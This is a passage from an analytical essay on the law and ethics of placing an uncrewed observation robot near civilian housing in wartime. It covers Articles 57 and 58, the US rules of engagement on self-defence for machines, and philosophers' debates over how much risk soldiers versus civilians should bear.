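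Quéguiner and Sassòli disagree about how attacker and defender share responsibility. Quéguiner holds that they share it equally, because only the defender controls the people and objects on its territory and only the attacker chooses the targets and weapons. Sassòli thinks the defender's obligations are weaker, and the text supports him, because a defender need only "endeavour" to remove civilians and "avoid" certain locations. But Quéguiner is surely right that one side's failure does not release the other. Even if the robot should never have been put beside the flats, an enemy planning to shell it must count the 40 residents as expected civilian harm. And if the enemy shells the place recklessly, the robot's owners may still be partly responsible for having put it there.

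A breach of Article 58 makes the state responsible, but Quéguiner notes that it does not expose the commander to criminal liability, whereas using human shields does. In a 2017 article, Jensen proposes criminal responsibility for defenders who fail to take appropriate and feasible precautions, partly to correct a perceived imbalance between their liability and that of attackers.

### Defenders with and without an alternative

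Two urban battles show how hard the duty is to apply. In Tskhinvali, during the 2008 war in Georgia, many South Ossetian fighters fired from homes and other civilian buildings while residents sheltered in the basements. An international fact-finding mission called this a "clear violation" of the duty not to locate military objectives in densely populated areas. During the Israeli siege of West Beirut, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) placed heavy weapons next to civilian objects. Quéguiner thinks it would be difficult to find a violation there, because the PLO had practically no other way to defend itself.

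In both cities the defenders fought from among civilians while under attack. The two judgements are hard to reconcile unless the fighters in Tskhinvali had usable positions away from the occupied basements and the defenders of West Beirut had none. An outsider who arrives after the fighting will often struggle to establish whether this was so.

Other cases are easier to judge. Iraq was accused during the 1990–91 Gulf War of dispersing military helicopters in residential areas and storing missiles in a school in Kuwait City. The only advantage of parking a helicopter among houses is cover or the protection of having civilians nearby. Switzerland, by contrast, worried that its people and any fighting would be crowded into the same valleys, and its army reportedly considered putting command posts in the basements of private houses.

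The observation robot could resemble either the parked helicopter or the guns in West Beirut, depending on how well it could work from the site 300 metres away. If it could do most of its job from there, its owners have an alternative that the defenders of West Beirut lacked. If a ridge blocks the view and the warnings would arrive too late to be useful, the owners may have no such alternative.

### A machine that can move without risking a soldier

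Jensen argued in a 2017 article that fighting in cities has left the feasibility standard unable to protect civilians adequately. Advanced technology, however, makes it easier for defenders to separate civilians from military objectives or protect them in other ways. Jensen concludes that what counts as practicable must expand, along with defenders' practical responsibilities.

Replacing soldiers with a robot weakens part of this argument. If three soldiers with binoculars were doing the robot's job, crossing 300 metres of open ground with an enemy drone overhead might kill them, and their commander could reasonably judge the move unfeasible. A robot making the same journey would at worst be wrecked. The British manual refers to risks to "troops" and the American one to risks to "forces". Even if a robot counts as part of the forces, its loss is a loss of equipment and capability. How much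 that loss may weigh morally against danger to civilians is a separate question. Sassòli's arguments from the wording and drafting of the Protocol apply to a robot as much as to a platoon, so military considerations still count. But his practical point about "sitting ducks" is much weaker when no soldier is exposed.

Having no crew therefore makes separation more feasible, but by less than it might seem. The success of the operation still counts, and the robot sees less from the new site. Nearby soldiers rely on its warnings to take cover, so moving it may endanger them. If it throws a track on the way, someone may have to go out and retrieve it, as Ukrainian residents have done.

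When the radio link is down, moving the robot is practicable only if it can drive itself. An army that never bought such a robot might say that it had no way to move the machine. Discussing reconnaissance, Quéguiner argues that attackers need not own sophisticated equipment to check their targets, but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. If "feasible" means the same thing for defenders, an army without self-driving robots has no duty to acquire them, while an army that has them must use their ability to drive themselves. The better-equipped army then has a greater duty to civilians than a militia does. Any standard based on what is practicable produces this difference, though it may seem unfair to that army.

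The plea also covers only the minutes after the link fails. Earlier that day an operator could have driven the robot almost anywhere.

### The ICRC's proposal on autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants states to agree new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict all others, partly by limiting them to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A block of flats is normally a civilian object even when it is empty, so the proposal would exclude these weapons from most of any town.

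Whether the proposal would exclude the observation robot depends on its gun. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC says that autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not make a system an autonomous weapon. If the robot's gun fires only on an operator's command, the robot falls outside the definition, even if it drives itself and chooses where to stand. If the gun can engage incoming drones by itself, as some existing defensive systems do, the robot falls inside the definition and the proposal would keep it away from the flats.

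The danger of attracting fire is the same in both cases, because an enemy gunner who wants to destroy the robot won't know or care which setting its gun is on. An unarmed robot that picked its own observation post beside a school would also fall outside the proposal. This doesn't make the definition wrong for the ICRC's purpose, which is to keep humans in control of the use of force. But even if states adopted everything the ICRC recommends, the siting of a robot that only stands and watches would still depend on Articles 57(1) and 58.

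Other work on autonomous weapons has the same focus. Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy in functions such as mobility can drastically affect how a system behaves, but hold that the legal questions arise mainly when autonomy is used for targeting. Their table of the most relevant legal obligations lists constant care under precautions in attack and omits Article 58.

### The robot beside the flats

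The law is most demanding before the robot arrives, when the commander choosing between the spot beside the flats and the site 300 metres away has time, a working link and an operator. If the farther site gives nearly as much warning, avoiding the flats is feasible and the commander must do so. If it gives much less, the commander can defend choosing the spot beside the flats on two grounds, the success of the operation and the residents' own need for warning. Neither article specifies how many minutes of warning outweigh the danger of attracting a shell.

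Once the drone has spotted the robot, an attack is more likely, and the duty of constant care requires someone to reconsider the choice. Staying becomes harder to justify if the robot can reach the other site. Moving probably fits Article 58 best, because it keeps some of the warning favoured under part (c) and complies with part (b) better than staying does. This holds only if the route and the new site don't bring the robot close to someone else's home.

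Withdrawing the robot would fully satisfy part (b) of Article 58. The article does not require an army to protect residents with this particular machine, and a siren or a soldier with a loudhailer might replace it. If the army has no replacement, withdrawal removes a precaution that was evidently feasible, since it was in place that morning.

When the link is down, nobody can make this reassessment from a distance. The duty still applies, but the people who bear it can only have met it in advance, through the behaviour they gave the machine. Jensen writes that military operators must design and use such systems so that they can exercise constant care even outside an attack. If a robot stops beside the flats because its makers provided for nothing else, the law may allow it to be there, but its owners would have trouble showing that they had taken care. The bomb-disposal team's experience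 suggests that links often fail among buildings, so an army that sends a robot among blocks of flats should plan where it will go when that happens.

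## What may a robot do under rules of engagement when it is threatened?

Articles 57 and 58 limit where the robot may stand. Its rules of engagement mainly determine whether it may shoot at the drone that has just spotted it. These rules usually treat force in self-defence differently from force used for the mission. The American rules are the best documented, but they give rights to commanders and service members, so applying them to an uncrewed machine takes some interpretation.

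### Self-defence and the mission in the US Standing Rules

The Standing Rules of Engagement are a 2005 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy without its classified passages. Under these rules, unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Service members may also defend themselves as individuals, though a commander may limit this when they act as part of a unit. Both rights include defending other American forces nearby.

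A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that authorities have designated for protection. It includes force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of such force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. People at any level of command may decide whether an attack is imminent, using the facts they have at the time.

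Shelling an observation robot impedes its mission, so under this wording it probably counts as a hostile act even if no soldier is in danger. But the right to respond belongs to people. A robot can exercise it only on behalf of a commander, and the robot beside the flats has lost contact with its commander.

The rules also limit the response. When time and circumstances permit, forces should warn the attacker and let it withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues, and no more than they need to stop it. The rules' term for this last limit is "proportionality", which is not to be confused with efforts to minimise collateral damage in offensive operations. A robot could therefore meet the self-defence test by firing just enough to bring down the drone, even if its stray rounds hit the flats. Its owners would still have to answer for those rounds under the law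 of war, which the same instruction requires American forces to follow in armed conflict.

Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise the defence of foreign civilians, which the rules class as collective self-defence. Without that authorisation, an American commander in a foreign city could cite the safety of nearby soldiers as grounds for shooting down the drone, but not the safety of the 40 people indoors.

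Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack it without waiting for a hostile act. A drone belonging to that force would be a target under the mission rules, whether or not it threatened anyone, so self-defence may not be the main issue in an open war. Self-defence would matter if those rules forbade firing near inhabited buildings, or if nobody could tell whose drone it was.

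### A drone lit up by a radar

In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016), Herb Lin (a Stanford cyber policy specialist, not the Lin of the Navy study) asked how the rules apply to unmanned aircraft. If a fire-control radar, which tracks a target so that a weapon can hit it, illuminates a crewed American aircraft, the crew may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile. Lin wondered whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. He didn't offer an answer, but expected it to depend on circumstances.

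The Standing Rules list signs that a surface-to-air weapon is about to attack, but the list is blank in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a radar lock. Even if it does, someone still has to decide whether a threat to an aircraft with no one aboard justifies killing the radar's operators.

In *The Problematic Nexus*, Klein argued that an unmanned aircraft normally has no right of self-defence, whether a radar is tracking it or a missile is already climbing towards it. Klein, a US Navy officer writing when the Predator was the only armed drone in the American inventory, reasoned that the "self" in unit self-defence means a person or persons, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. He made exceptions for aircraft valuable enough to count as national assets and for equipment essential to the mission. He recommended designating armed drones as mission-essential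 until factories could make them in significant numbers. Few of the cheap ground robots now in Ukraine would qualify for these exceptions.

Some theories of unit self-defence support Klein's position better than others. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, holds that a unit defending itself is the state defending itself on a small scale. If so, it should make little difference whether the part of the armed forces under attack has a crew.

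*The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (2012), which Trumbull, a State Department lawyer, wrote in a private capacity, rejects Dinstein's theory. Trumbull notes that states must report acts of national self-defence to the UN Security Council, and that the American rules of 2000 expressly separated national from unit self-defence. He also thinks that if a drunken soldier fires a single shot across a border, the unit under fire should be entitled to respond, but the shot should not count as an armed attack on the whole country. He concludes that unit self-defence is an independent right in customary law, and perhaps an extension of each soldier's right to protect his own life. If the right does come from there, a robot with no one aboard has a weaker claim to it. The robot may still have some claim, because a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that Trumbull quotes defines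 self-defence to include protecting one's property.

The text of the Standing Rules supports using force to defend the robot. The authorities can designate property for protection, and one section even covers government wreckage at sea. Under that section, if foreign forces use force to disrupt the recovery of vital American property, that is a hostile act, and American forces will counter it with proportionate measures, even if nobody is aboard the wreck. Klein is probably right that a machine has no right of self-defence, but that doesn't bar people from using force to protect it. The operator in Lin's example could well have authority to destroy the radar if the drone's mission or designation justified it.

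### A robot with a patient on board

A robot carrying a wounded soldier has a person to defend. In *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, Retter (2024) argues that such a robot should carry small arms and be able to use them without a human decision. She models the robot on human medics. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medics from attack and lets them carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients against unlawful violence.

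Retter accepts that a robot has no life to preserve, which counts against letting it shoot to protect itself. But she argues that the Convention protects medical vehicles even when they are empty, because they will be needed for later casualties. A robot that survives an attack can collect more wounded, so she would let it defend itself for their benefit. Her case for letting it defend a patient already on board is simpler, because a human life is directly at stake.

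She would require the robot to be highly certain that an attack is unlawful, and to try speech and non-lethal means before lethal force. It may not shoot to resist capture or an enemy inspection. It would also have to defend its patient against its own side, and armies may not want to buy a robot that does this.

Retter's reasoning about later patients resembles an argument for protecting the observation robot, which could give the residents more warnings if it survives. Legally, however, a medical robot may shoot only because an attack on it is unlawful, while an enemy may lawfully attack an observation robot. The observation robot's side may lawfully fire back as part of the fighting, but it cannot rely on the medical robot's justification.

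### Holding fire because nobody is on board

Ronald Arkin is an American roboticist known for the ethical governor, a software check on a robot's lethal actions. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which Retter draws on, he argues that because a robot need not preserve itself, it can take risks to find out what an approaching person intends and require strong evidence of hostility before it responds. Retter extends this to having the robot wait until it comes under fire, which few commanders would ask of a soldier at a checkpoint. Retter also suggests that the robot might place itself between the shooter and its patient.

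Klein applies a similar idea to identifying targets. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect their crews. In one attack, pilots bombed what they took for a column of troops and killed many refugees. Some critics thought the pilots might have recognised the column from lower down. Klein recommends generally flying unmanned aircraft lower than crewed ones, which puts the machine in more danger but makes targets easier to identify.

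Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), proposes a rule of restraint for swarms. In his example, a swarm of autonomous aircraft is patrolling a disputed border when a missile radar locks on to it. The swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5–10% of its aircraft. Under his rule, the aircraft may dodge, but they may not attack the missile or its launcher until the missile has detonated. They may fire first only to protect human life. Leys is concerned with crises in which a mistaken shot could start a war, and he thinks the delay would give humans more time to take control.

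John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, proposed in 2006 that autonomous machines should attack only other machines and weapons, and that a human should decide whenever the target was a person. He compared this to aiming at an archer's bow or arrow rather than at the archer. The rule works well when the enemy's machine is also unmanned, but less well for Lin's radar, because a missile aimed only at the antenna could still kill the crew beside it.

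Losing a robot is sometimes too serious to accept, although all these proposals treat it as acceptable. A swarm can carry on after losing 5% of its members, but a lone observation robot that takes the first hit may be unable to do its job. Soldiers who relied on its warnings could then die, and so could residents. If an evacuation robot is lost, casualties it would have reached the next day could die too. Arkin's argument removes the robot's own survival as a reason to shoot, but it leaves open how much moral weight to give the interests of everyone who depends on the robot.

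### What loose and tight rules have cost

Much of the evidence on restraint concerns human soldiers in Afghanistan. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied self-defence there. One investigator told Gaston that the way American troops in particular used self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Gaston cites military research that supports this investigator's view. The US Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties occurred in self-defence situations, and a Defense Department study found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were one of the leading causes.

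Some of these mistakes fit Arkin's account of people who fear for their lives. An American commander described soldiers at a checkpoint firing on a speeding car that turned out to be taking a pregnant woman to hospital. A robot in their place could have let the car come closer.

Others look more like errors of interpretation. A British journalist watched American soldiers in Helmand shoot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerrycan because they associated such cans with home-made bombs. He was unarmed and carried no bomb materials. The soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came for the body, but their superiors refused. Nothing in the account suggests that the soldiers panicked. Software that had learned to associate the cans with bombs would make the same mistake, even though it cannot panic.

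Gaston's interviews cannot establish how often soldiers made such errors or how many lives a stricter standard would have saved, but they do show that restraint carries risks. Most European forces took a narrower view of self-defence, and a British soldier told her that this meant a much higher risk of men coming home in body bags. Narrow rules can also leave civilians unprotected. An investigator who had worked in the Central African Republic said that armed gangs there taunted French troops, knowing the troops' rules would prevent them from intervening.

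Christopher Amore, a former US Army platoon leader in Iraq, argues against tight restraint in *Rules of Engagement* (2013), an article with the same title as the military lawyers' chapter. His main example is the ambush at Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan on 8 September 2009, when more than 50 fighters attacked a patrol of Afghan and American troops. An American officer who was cut off asked for artillery, but commanders at the base refused because the target was too close to the village, and he and three others died.

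The official investigation supports Amore only in part. The investigator blamed inadequate leadership at battalion level, and one of the officers the army reprimanded said the rules had not constrained him. But the investigator also found that leaders in the battle believed the rules were holding back support. Amore's argument rests on a soldier's right to stay alive, so it carries very little weight for a robot unless losing the robot would expose soldiers.

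Restraint may also help the side that practises it. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces caused civilian casualties led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The effect appeared over the longer run, which they took as a sign of revenge. They found no similar reaction in Iraq.

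Matching districts by past violence is sensible, but it cannot rule out every other explanation, such as a new offensive that raises both civilian casualties and later attacks. The lack of an effect in Iraq is also a good reason not to apply the Afghan figure elsewhere. In a war between regular armies, where the enemy doesn't depend on angry villagers for recruits, the military benefit of restraint could be much smaller, though the villagers would benefit just as much.

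### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large, unarmed American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared strikes on Iranian sites and then called them off. He said a general had told him that the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he did not think was proportionate to the downing of an unmanned drone.

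Trump's reasoning resembles a legal argument made the following year by Leys, who suggests that if an attack threatens only a machine, and firing back would endanger enemy lives, proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. Leys concedes that not all experts would agree, since the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* assumes that an attack on property can count as an armed attack. Trump's decision is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a president can have many reasons not to start a war. But it shows that a government can treat the loss of a costly machine as less serious than the loss of a crew.

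Trump also said he found it hard to believe that the downing was intentional. Leys cites a press report of the remark and makes the general point that calling an incident a mistake can help leaders back down, even when it was not one.

This kind of restraint gives an enemy more reason to target machines if it expects a milder response to their destruction. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to hit it. Choosing machines as targets makes aircrews safer but increases the danger to anyone who lives near a robot.

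### American policy since 2025

The United States had been moving towards more protection for civilians. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported that in December 2023 the Pentagon issued the entire Defense Department orders on reducing civilian harm.

Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense in early 2025, reversed course. Within months the Pentagon had cut the staff who prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90%, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, which relies partly on unnamed officials. At the start of the war with Iran in 2026, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" (Defense News, *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals*, 2026). In the first hours of that war, an American missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed almost 170 people,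 most of them children. Officials said the planners had never received intelligence that the building had become a school.

The same account reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in the spring of 2026 that the staff cuts may have broken the law. The department was later considering restoring up to half of the posts, which would require Hegseth's signature. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, although it had co-founded the effort.

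None of this shows that the text of the Standing Rules has changed. They remain in effect by their own terms until someone rescinds them, but outsiders cannot readily tell whether anyone has, or see the classified rules for a particular operation. Minab was also a planned strike that relied on outdated information, so we can learn little from it about self-defence. The number of people whose job is to notice and investigate harm to civilians has visibly changed. An army that gives robots authority to shoot needs those people to find out whether the robots are making mistakes.

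### Fire back, warn, absorb the attack or leave

If the observation robot were American and its link worked, its commander could probably authorise it to shoot at the drone. In an open war, the drone would belong to a force already declared hostile. Otherwise, the commander could argue that a drone passing a robot's position to artillery shows hostile intent. That inference is stronger than the one some troops in Afghanistan drew from a man with a phone. Canning would not object either, because the target is a machine with nobody inside.

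If the robot fires up at the drone from beside a block of flats, rounds may go through the upper windows. The risk to the 40 residents counts under the law of war, whichever rule of engagement authorised the shot. Shooting may not save the robot either, since the drone could already have passed on its location. With the link down, no commander can judge any of this, so the robot would have to rely on authority given earlier by someone who may not have foreseen the situation.

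The American rules favour warning the attacker when there is time, but this is of little use against a drone whose pilot is kilometres away. The robot can still warn the residents over its short-range channel. This involves no force, so it needs no finding of hostile intent, and a false alarm does far less harm than a mistaken shot.

Arkin's argument seems to imply that the robot should absorb the attack. Holding fire would keep its gun from hurting anyone, but its presence would still endanger the residents, because the attack would land a few metres from their homes. Leys's swarm, by contrast, is attacked in the air over a border. Leys's exception for human life might even allow the robot to shoot first, because the munition threatens the residents as well as the machine.

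Leaving deals with that danger more directly. A robot needs no right of self-defence to drive away, but it does need an instruction, because its last order was to watch from this spot. Leys proposes that an autonomous weapon out of contact for a set time, such as 72 hours, should stop hunting targets and fire only in self-defence. His proposal changes when the weapon may shoot but does not cover where it should go. The wider definition of rules of engagement in the *Sanremo Handbook* would let a commander include an instruction to move away from inhabited buildings. An American commander would have to put that instruction in the operations order before the robot set out.

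## How much risk may civilians be made to bear for the robot and its mission?

If the observation robot's owners move it away from the flats, they may lose some warning time or the machine itself, and somebody has to decide how much of that loss they should accept to keep the residents safe. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over a similar trade-off for soldiers, but in most of their arguments they assume that whoever takes the extra risk could die.

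### The quarrel over soldiers

Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, a soldier who attacks a military target is not to blame for civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, as long as they are not disproportionate to the value of the target. The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought this was too lenient. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he proposed what became known as double intention: soldiers must also intend to avoid killing civilians, and act on that intention by taking measures to protect them, even at greater risk to themselves.

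Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans might have come out shooting. The legal philosopher Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, puts invented numbers on the case. If there are Germans in the cellar, a warning gives Richards a 50% chance of death or injury. If only one cellar in ten holds Germans, his risk falls to 5%. Without a warning, any civilians in the cellar are certain to suffer death or injury. Luban divides the risk that soldiers put on civilians by the risk they spare themselves, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. Here he makes it 20 to 1. (A stricter count gives 18 to 1, since one cellar in ten has no civilians in it, but this hardly weakens his point.)

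In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, defended a different ranking, with civilians under the state's effective control first, then the state's soldiers, then civilians outside its control. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform whose life is as precious as anyone's, and that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger it. They also argue that a state is responsible for protecting people of any nationality where it has effective control, but not elsewhere. They conclude that in enemy-held territory an army should warn residents and try to limit the harm to them, but should not order soldiers into extra danger for those who stay. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, imagine a soldier asking the state what justifies that extra danger, and find no compelling answer.

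Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied that the only distinction that matters is between combatants and noncombatants. Suppose Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has captured an Israeli kibbutz and Israeli soldiers must retake it. The people inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or villagers brought from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers owe all four groups the same care. Their guideline, quoted in *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009), is to fight near the other side's noncombatants as carefully as if they were one's own citizens.

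The two pairs continued the argument in The New York Review of Books. Kasher and Yadlin objected that a kibbutz in Israel is under Israeli control, so the example misses their point. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army in control of a place would have no need to attack it. Kasher and Yadlin also cited more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. They accepted that soldiers must bear some "cost" to spare civilians, but held that this need not include being put in jeopardy. Margalit and Walzer pointed out that some people never leave, because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go, and that finding out whether anyone remains usually puts soldiers in danger.

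Walzer (2016) concluded that Kasher and Yadlin's position amounts to asking soldiers to take no additional risk. But he also noted that they uphold proportionality, which will sometimes force soldiers to take that risk anyway by ruling out the attack that is safer for them.

McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but rejects most of their reasoning and all of Kasher and Yadlin's. He imagines his mother sending him on a dangerous errand and telling him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to protect him would not permit him to hurt them. Likewise, he argues, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot entitle them to do more harm to strangers than they could otherwise justify.

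His own argument for making soldiers take risks is mainly that risk is part of their job, as it is for firefighters and police officers, and that killing someone is generally worse than letting someone die, even if the person who dies is oneself. He adds that soldiers defending their own country have special ties to the people they defend.

Luban starts from the equal worth of all lives. He infers that soldiers should not put a larger risk on civilians to spare themselves a smaller one, so the ratio should never exceed one. He then argues that the soldier's professional honour pushes the acceptable ratio lower still, at least when the soldiers' own violence creates the danger. An American officer he consulted put the first idea well, saying that a soldier need not treat his life as worth less than a civilian's but must not treat it as worth more. (Luban heard from only four officers, most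 of them teachers of military ethics, so this tells us little about what armies think.)

### What is left when the soldier is a machine

Assume that the robot feels nothing and has no interests of its own. Much of the quarrel then disappears.

Luban distinguishes two reasons to care whether a soldier survives. The soldier is a human being, and he is also what armies call an asset, someone useful for winning. Luban objects to adding the second value to the first, because an army that treats a soldier as an asset may order him to his death if that helps the mission, and so has already set aside his interest in living. A robot is only an asset, so its survival matters only for what it does for people.

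Kasher and Yadlin's reason for ranking soldiers above some civilians doesn't apply to a robot either, because a robot is not a citizen in uniform who can ask what justifies the danger. A wrecked robot is a loss that puts no soldier in danger, and they say an army should accept such losses. The two camps disagree about soldiers, but they should agree that an army may not endanger civilians just to keep a machine intact.

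The usual limit on how much risk a soldier must accept also does not apply to a robot. Margalit and Walzer do not ask soldiers to take suicidal risks, and Luban thinks Richards's warning would have been heroic, and so beyond his duty, if it had really carried a 50% chance of death or injury. These limits exist for the soldier's sake, so a robot's owners might have to order it moved even if the move carried a 90% chance of losing it.

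What remains is the robot's cost, its mission and the people it protects.

The robot's cost matters because its owners could have spent the money on something else, including other ways of protecting people. If a factory can replace the robot within a week, its price is a poor reason to leave 40 people in danger. Losing the unit's only robot is more serious, mainly because nobody will do its work until a replacement arrives.

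The value of the mission depends on its purpose. McMahan holds that if a war's aims are unjust, achieving them cannot justify any harm to innocent people. Nearly everyone who fights believes his cause is just, so McMahan wants the law to restrain both sides equally. A commander who writes a robot's instructions will likewise assume his side is right, and the residents need some protection in case he is wrong.

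Traditional military ethics requires soldiers to take extra risk at least up to the point of mission failure, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011). The observation robot could leave its spot without failing its mission, because it could still serve the commander's intent from the other site.

In the running case, most of the mission's value is the lives that the robot's warnings protect. A planner who has already counted the soldiers and residents it warns should not add extra weight because the robot is "mission-essential", since that would count the same people twice.

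Luban also warns against crediting a soldier with all the lives he might save later, since the civilian who dies might have been a surgeon who would also have saved lives. Similarly, a robot's owners can fairly count the people who depend on its warnings tonight, but not everyone it might help over the next year. McMahan is more permissive, and allows an army to protect its fighters in ways that do some harm to civilians if the fighters' survival is needed to win a just war and fewer innocent people will die in the end. The survival of a single observation robot would rarely meet those conditions.

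Kasher and Yadlin complain that Walzer's phrase "some risk" is too vague, and they worry that each commander would interpret it according to personal taste. Their complaint is stronger for robots than for soldiers. A human patrol can at least argue about the phrase on the spot, but somebody has to decide beforehand how much a robot should sacrifice, and for whom, if it loses its communications link.

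### If losing the robot means sending a patrol

The most serious challenge to treating a robot as expendable is that soldiers may have to replace it. Suppose that the only other site is so exposed that the enemy is sure to destroy the robot there. The unit has no spare, so three soldiers would take over, each with a 2% chance of being killed. If the robot instead stays beside the flats, it adds 0.1 percentage points to each resident's chance of being killed. (All these figures are invented, and the patrol would give the same warnings as the robot.)

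On average, moving the robot would lead to 0.06 soldiers' deaths and leaving it would lead to 0.04 residents' deaths, so the risk transfer ratio is two to three. Luban's simple rule of equal worth would permit the robot to stay. His stricter standard might require the soldiers to take over, but he derives it for harm from an army's own weapons, and here the enemy would fire the shells.

So a robot can matter morally almost as much as a patrol, but only because a patrol might have to replace it. The commander must multiply the danger to the soldiers by the chance that he would actually send them. If that chance is one in two, moving the robot leads to only 0.03 soldiers' deaths on average. The ratio then rises to four to three, and even the simple rule favours moving the robot. If the unit has a second robot in its truck, no soldiers need to take over, so the commander can leave the danger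 to them out of the calculation.

Without the robot, a commander would not necessarily send a patrol. The post may not justify risking three people, even if it justified risking a robot. Luban makes a related point about soldiers choosing between two ways of attacking a building: the army might also go round it, wait or withdraw. If the commander would abandon the post rather than man it, he cannot cite the patrol's safety as a reason to keep the robot beside the flats.

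Whether the patrol's members volunteered or were conscripted may also matter. One reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that professional soldiers accept death and injury as an occupational risk, but that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts. McMahan replies to this kind of objection that fair conscription into a necessary army can create the same duties as volunteering. He makes an exception for people conscripted unjustly, though he thinks this is rare in a just war. If the patrol's members were such people, the case for making them take the residents' place in danger would be weaker. Sending a robot in the first place avoids putting unjustly conscripted people in that danger, which is a reason to prefer it.

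### Sparing soldiers and shifting the burden

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that nobody should order a person to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve a good aim in a way that safer means cannot. He concludes that commanders have a duty to use a remote-controlled aircraft if it can do a pilot's job as well as the pilot can. The idea is appealing in bomb disposal, where it would be wrong to send a technician for the sake of tradition if a robot can defuse the bomb.

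Strawser's principle applies only if the safer means doesn't violate the demands of justice. The principle supports replacing a patrol beside the flats with a robot, but not leaving the robot there longer or putting it closer to the building on the grounds that nobody on board can get hurt. Those choices put the risk on the residents, whose claim to avoid unnecessary risk is at least as strong as a soldier's.

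In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch warned that such weapons could make it easier for leaders to go to war and shift the burden of conflict from soldiers to civilians. The argument depends on the assumption that fear of losing troops restrains governments. If machines remove that fear while civilians still live where the fighting happens, there may be more fighting, and civilians may suffer a larger share of the harm.

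Civilians can bear a larger share of the risk without being in more danger. Suppose that a patrol of three soldiers beside the flats faces an expected loss of 0.06 soldiers' lives and imposes an expected loss of 0.04 residents' lives. If a robot that draws exactly as much fire replaces the patrol, the residents' share of the danger rises from 40% to 100%, but no resident is worse off and the three soldiers are safer. The residents therefore can't complain that a burden has been shifted onto them. They can complain if the army then leaves the robot in place twice as long because no soldiers are at risk, since that doubles their expected loss to 0.08.

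Even before autonomous weapons, critics accused the United States of using remotely piloted aircraft to shift risk from its own personnel to civilians in remote areas, as the American law professors Anderson and Waxman note in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012). They also illustrate the appeal of robots with the example of small machines scouting a city ahead of peacekeepers who face snipers and ambushes.

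Kosovo gives some support to the claim that low-risk technology makes intervention easier, since Luban thinks President Clinton would not have intervened if he had needed ground troops. But the same case makes the burden-shifting argument less decisive, because the intervention was meant to protect Albanian civilians from Serbian forces. McMahan notes that if states had to bear every extra risk themselves, they would be less likely to intervene, and some of the people they might have rescued would be worse off. He still condemns NATO for shifting virtually all the risk to civilians.

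A government might also claim that it must be allowed to put more risk on foreign civilians, because voters will support a just war only if hardly any of their own soldiers die. Luban rejects this because it would reward cowardice by allowing an army to do more harm the less its public was willing to suffer. The claim is even weaker for robots, since voters would have to be unwilling to lose machines rather than soldiers.

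A commander can usefully ask whether the post would be worth keeping if soldiers manned it. If he would withdraw the soldiers only for their own safety, leaving a robot there may be fine. If he would withdraw them partly because they were drawing fire onto the flats, that reason also applies to the robot.

### When the enemy fires the shot

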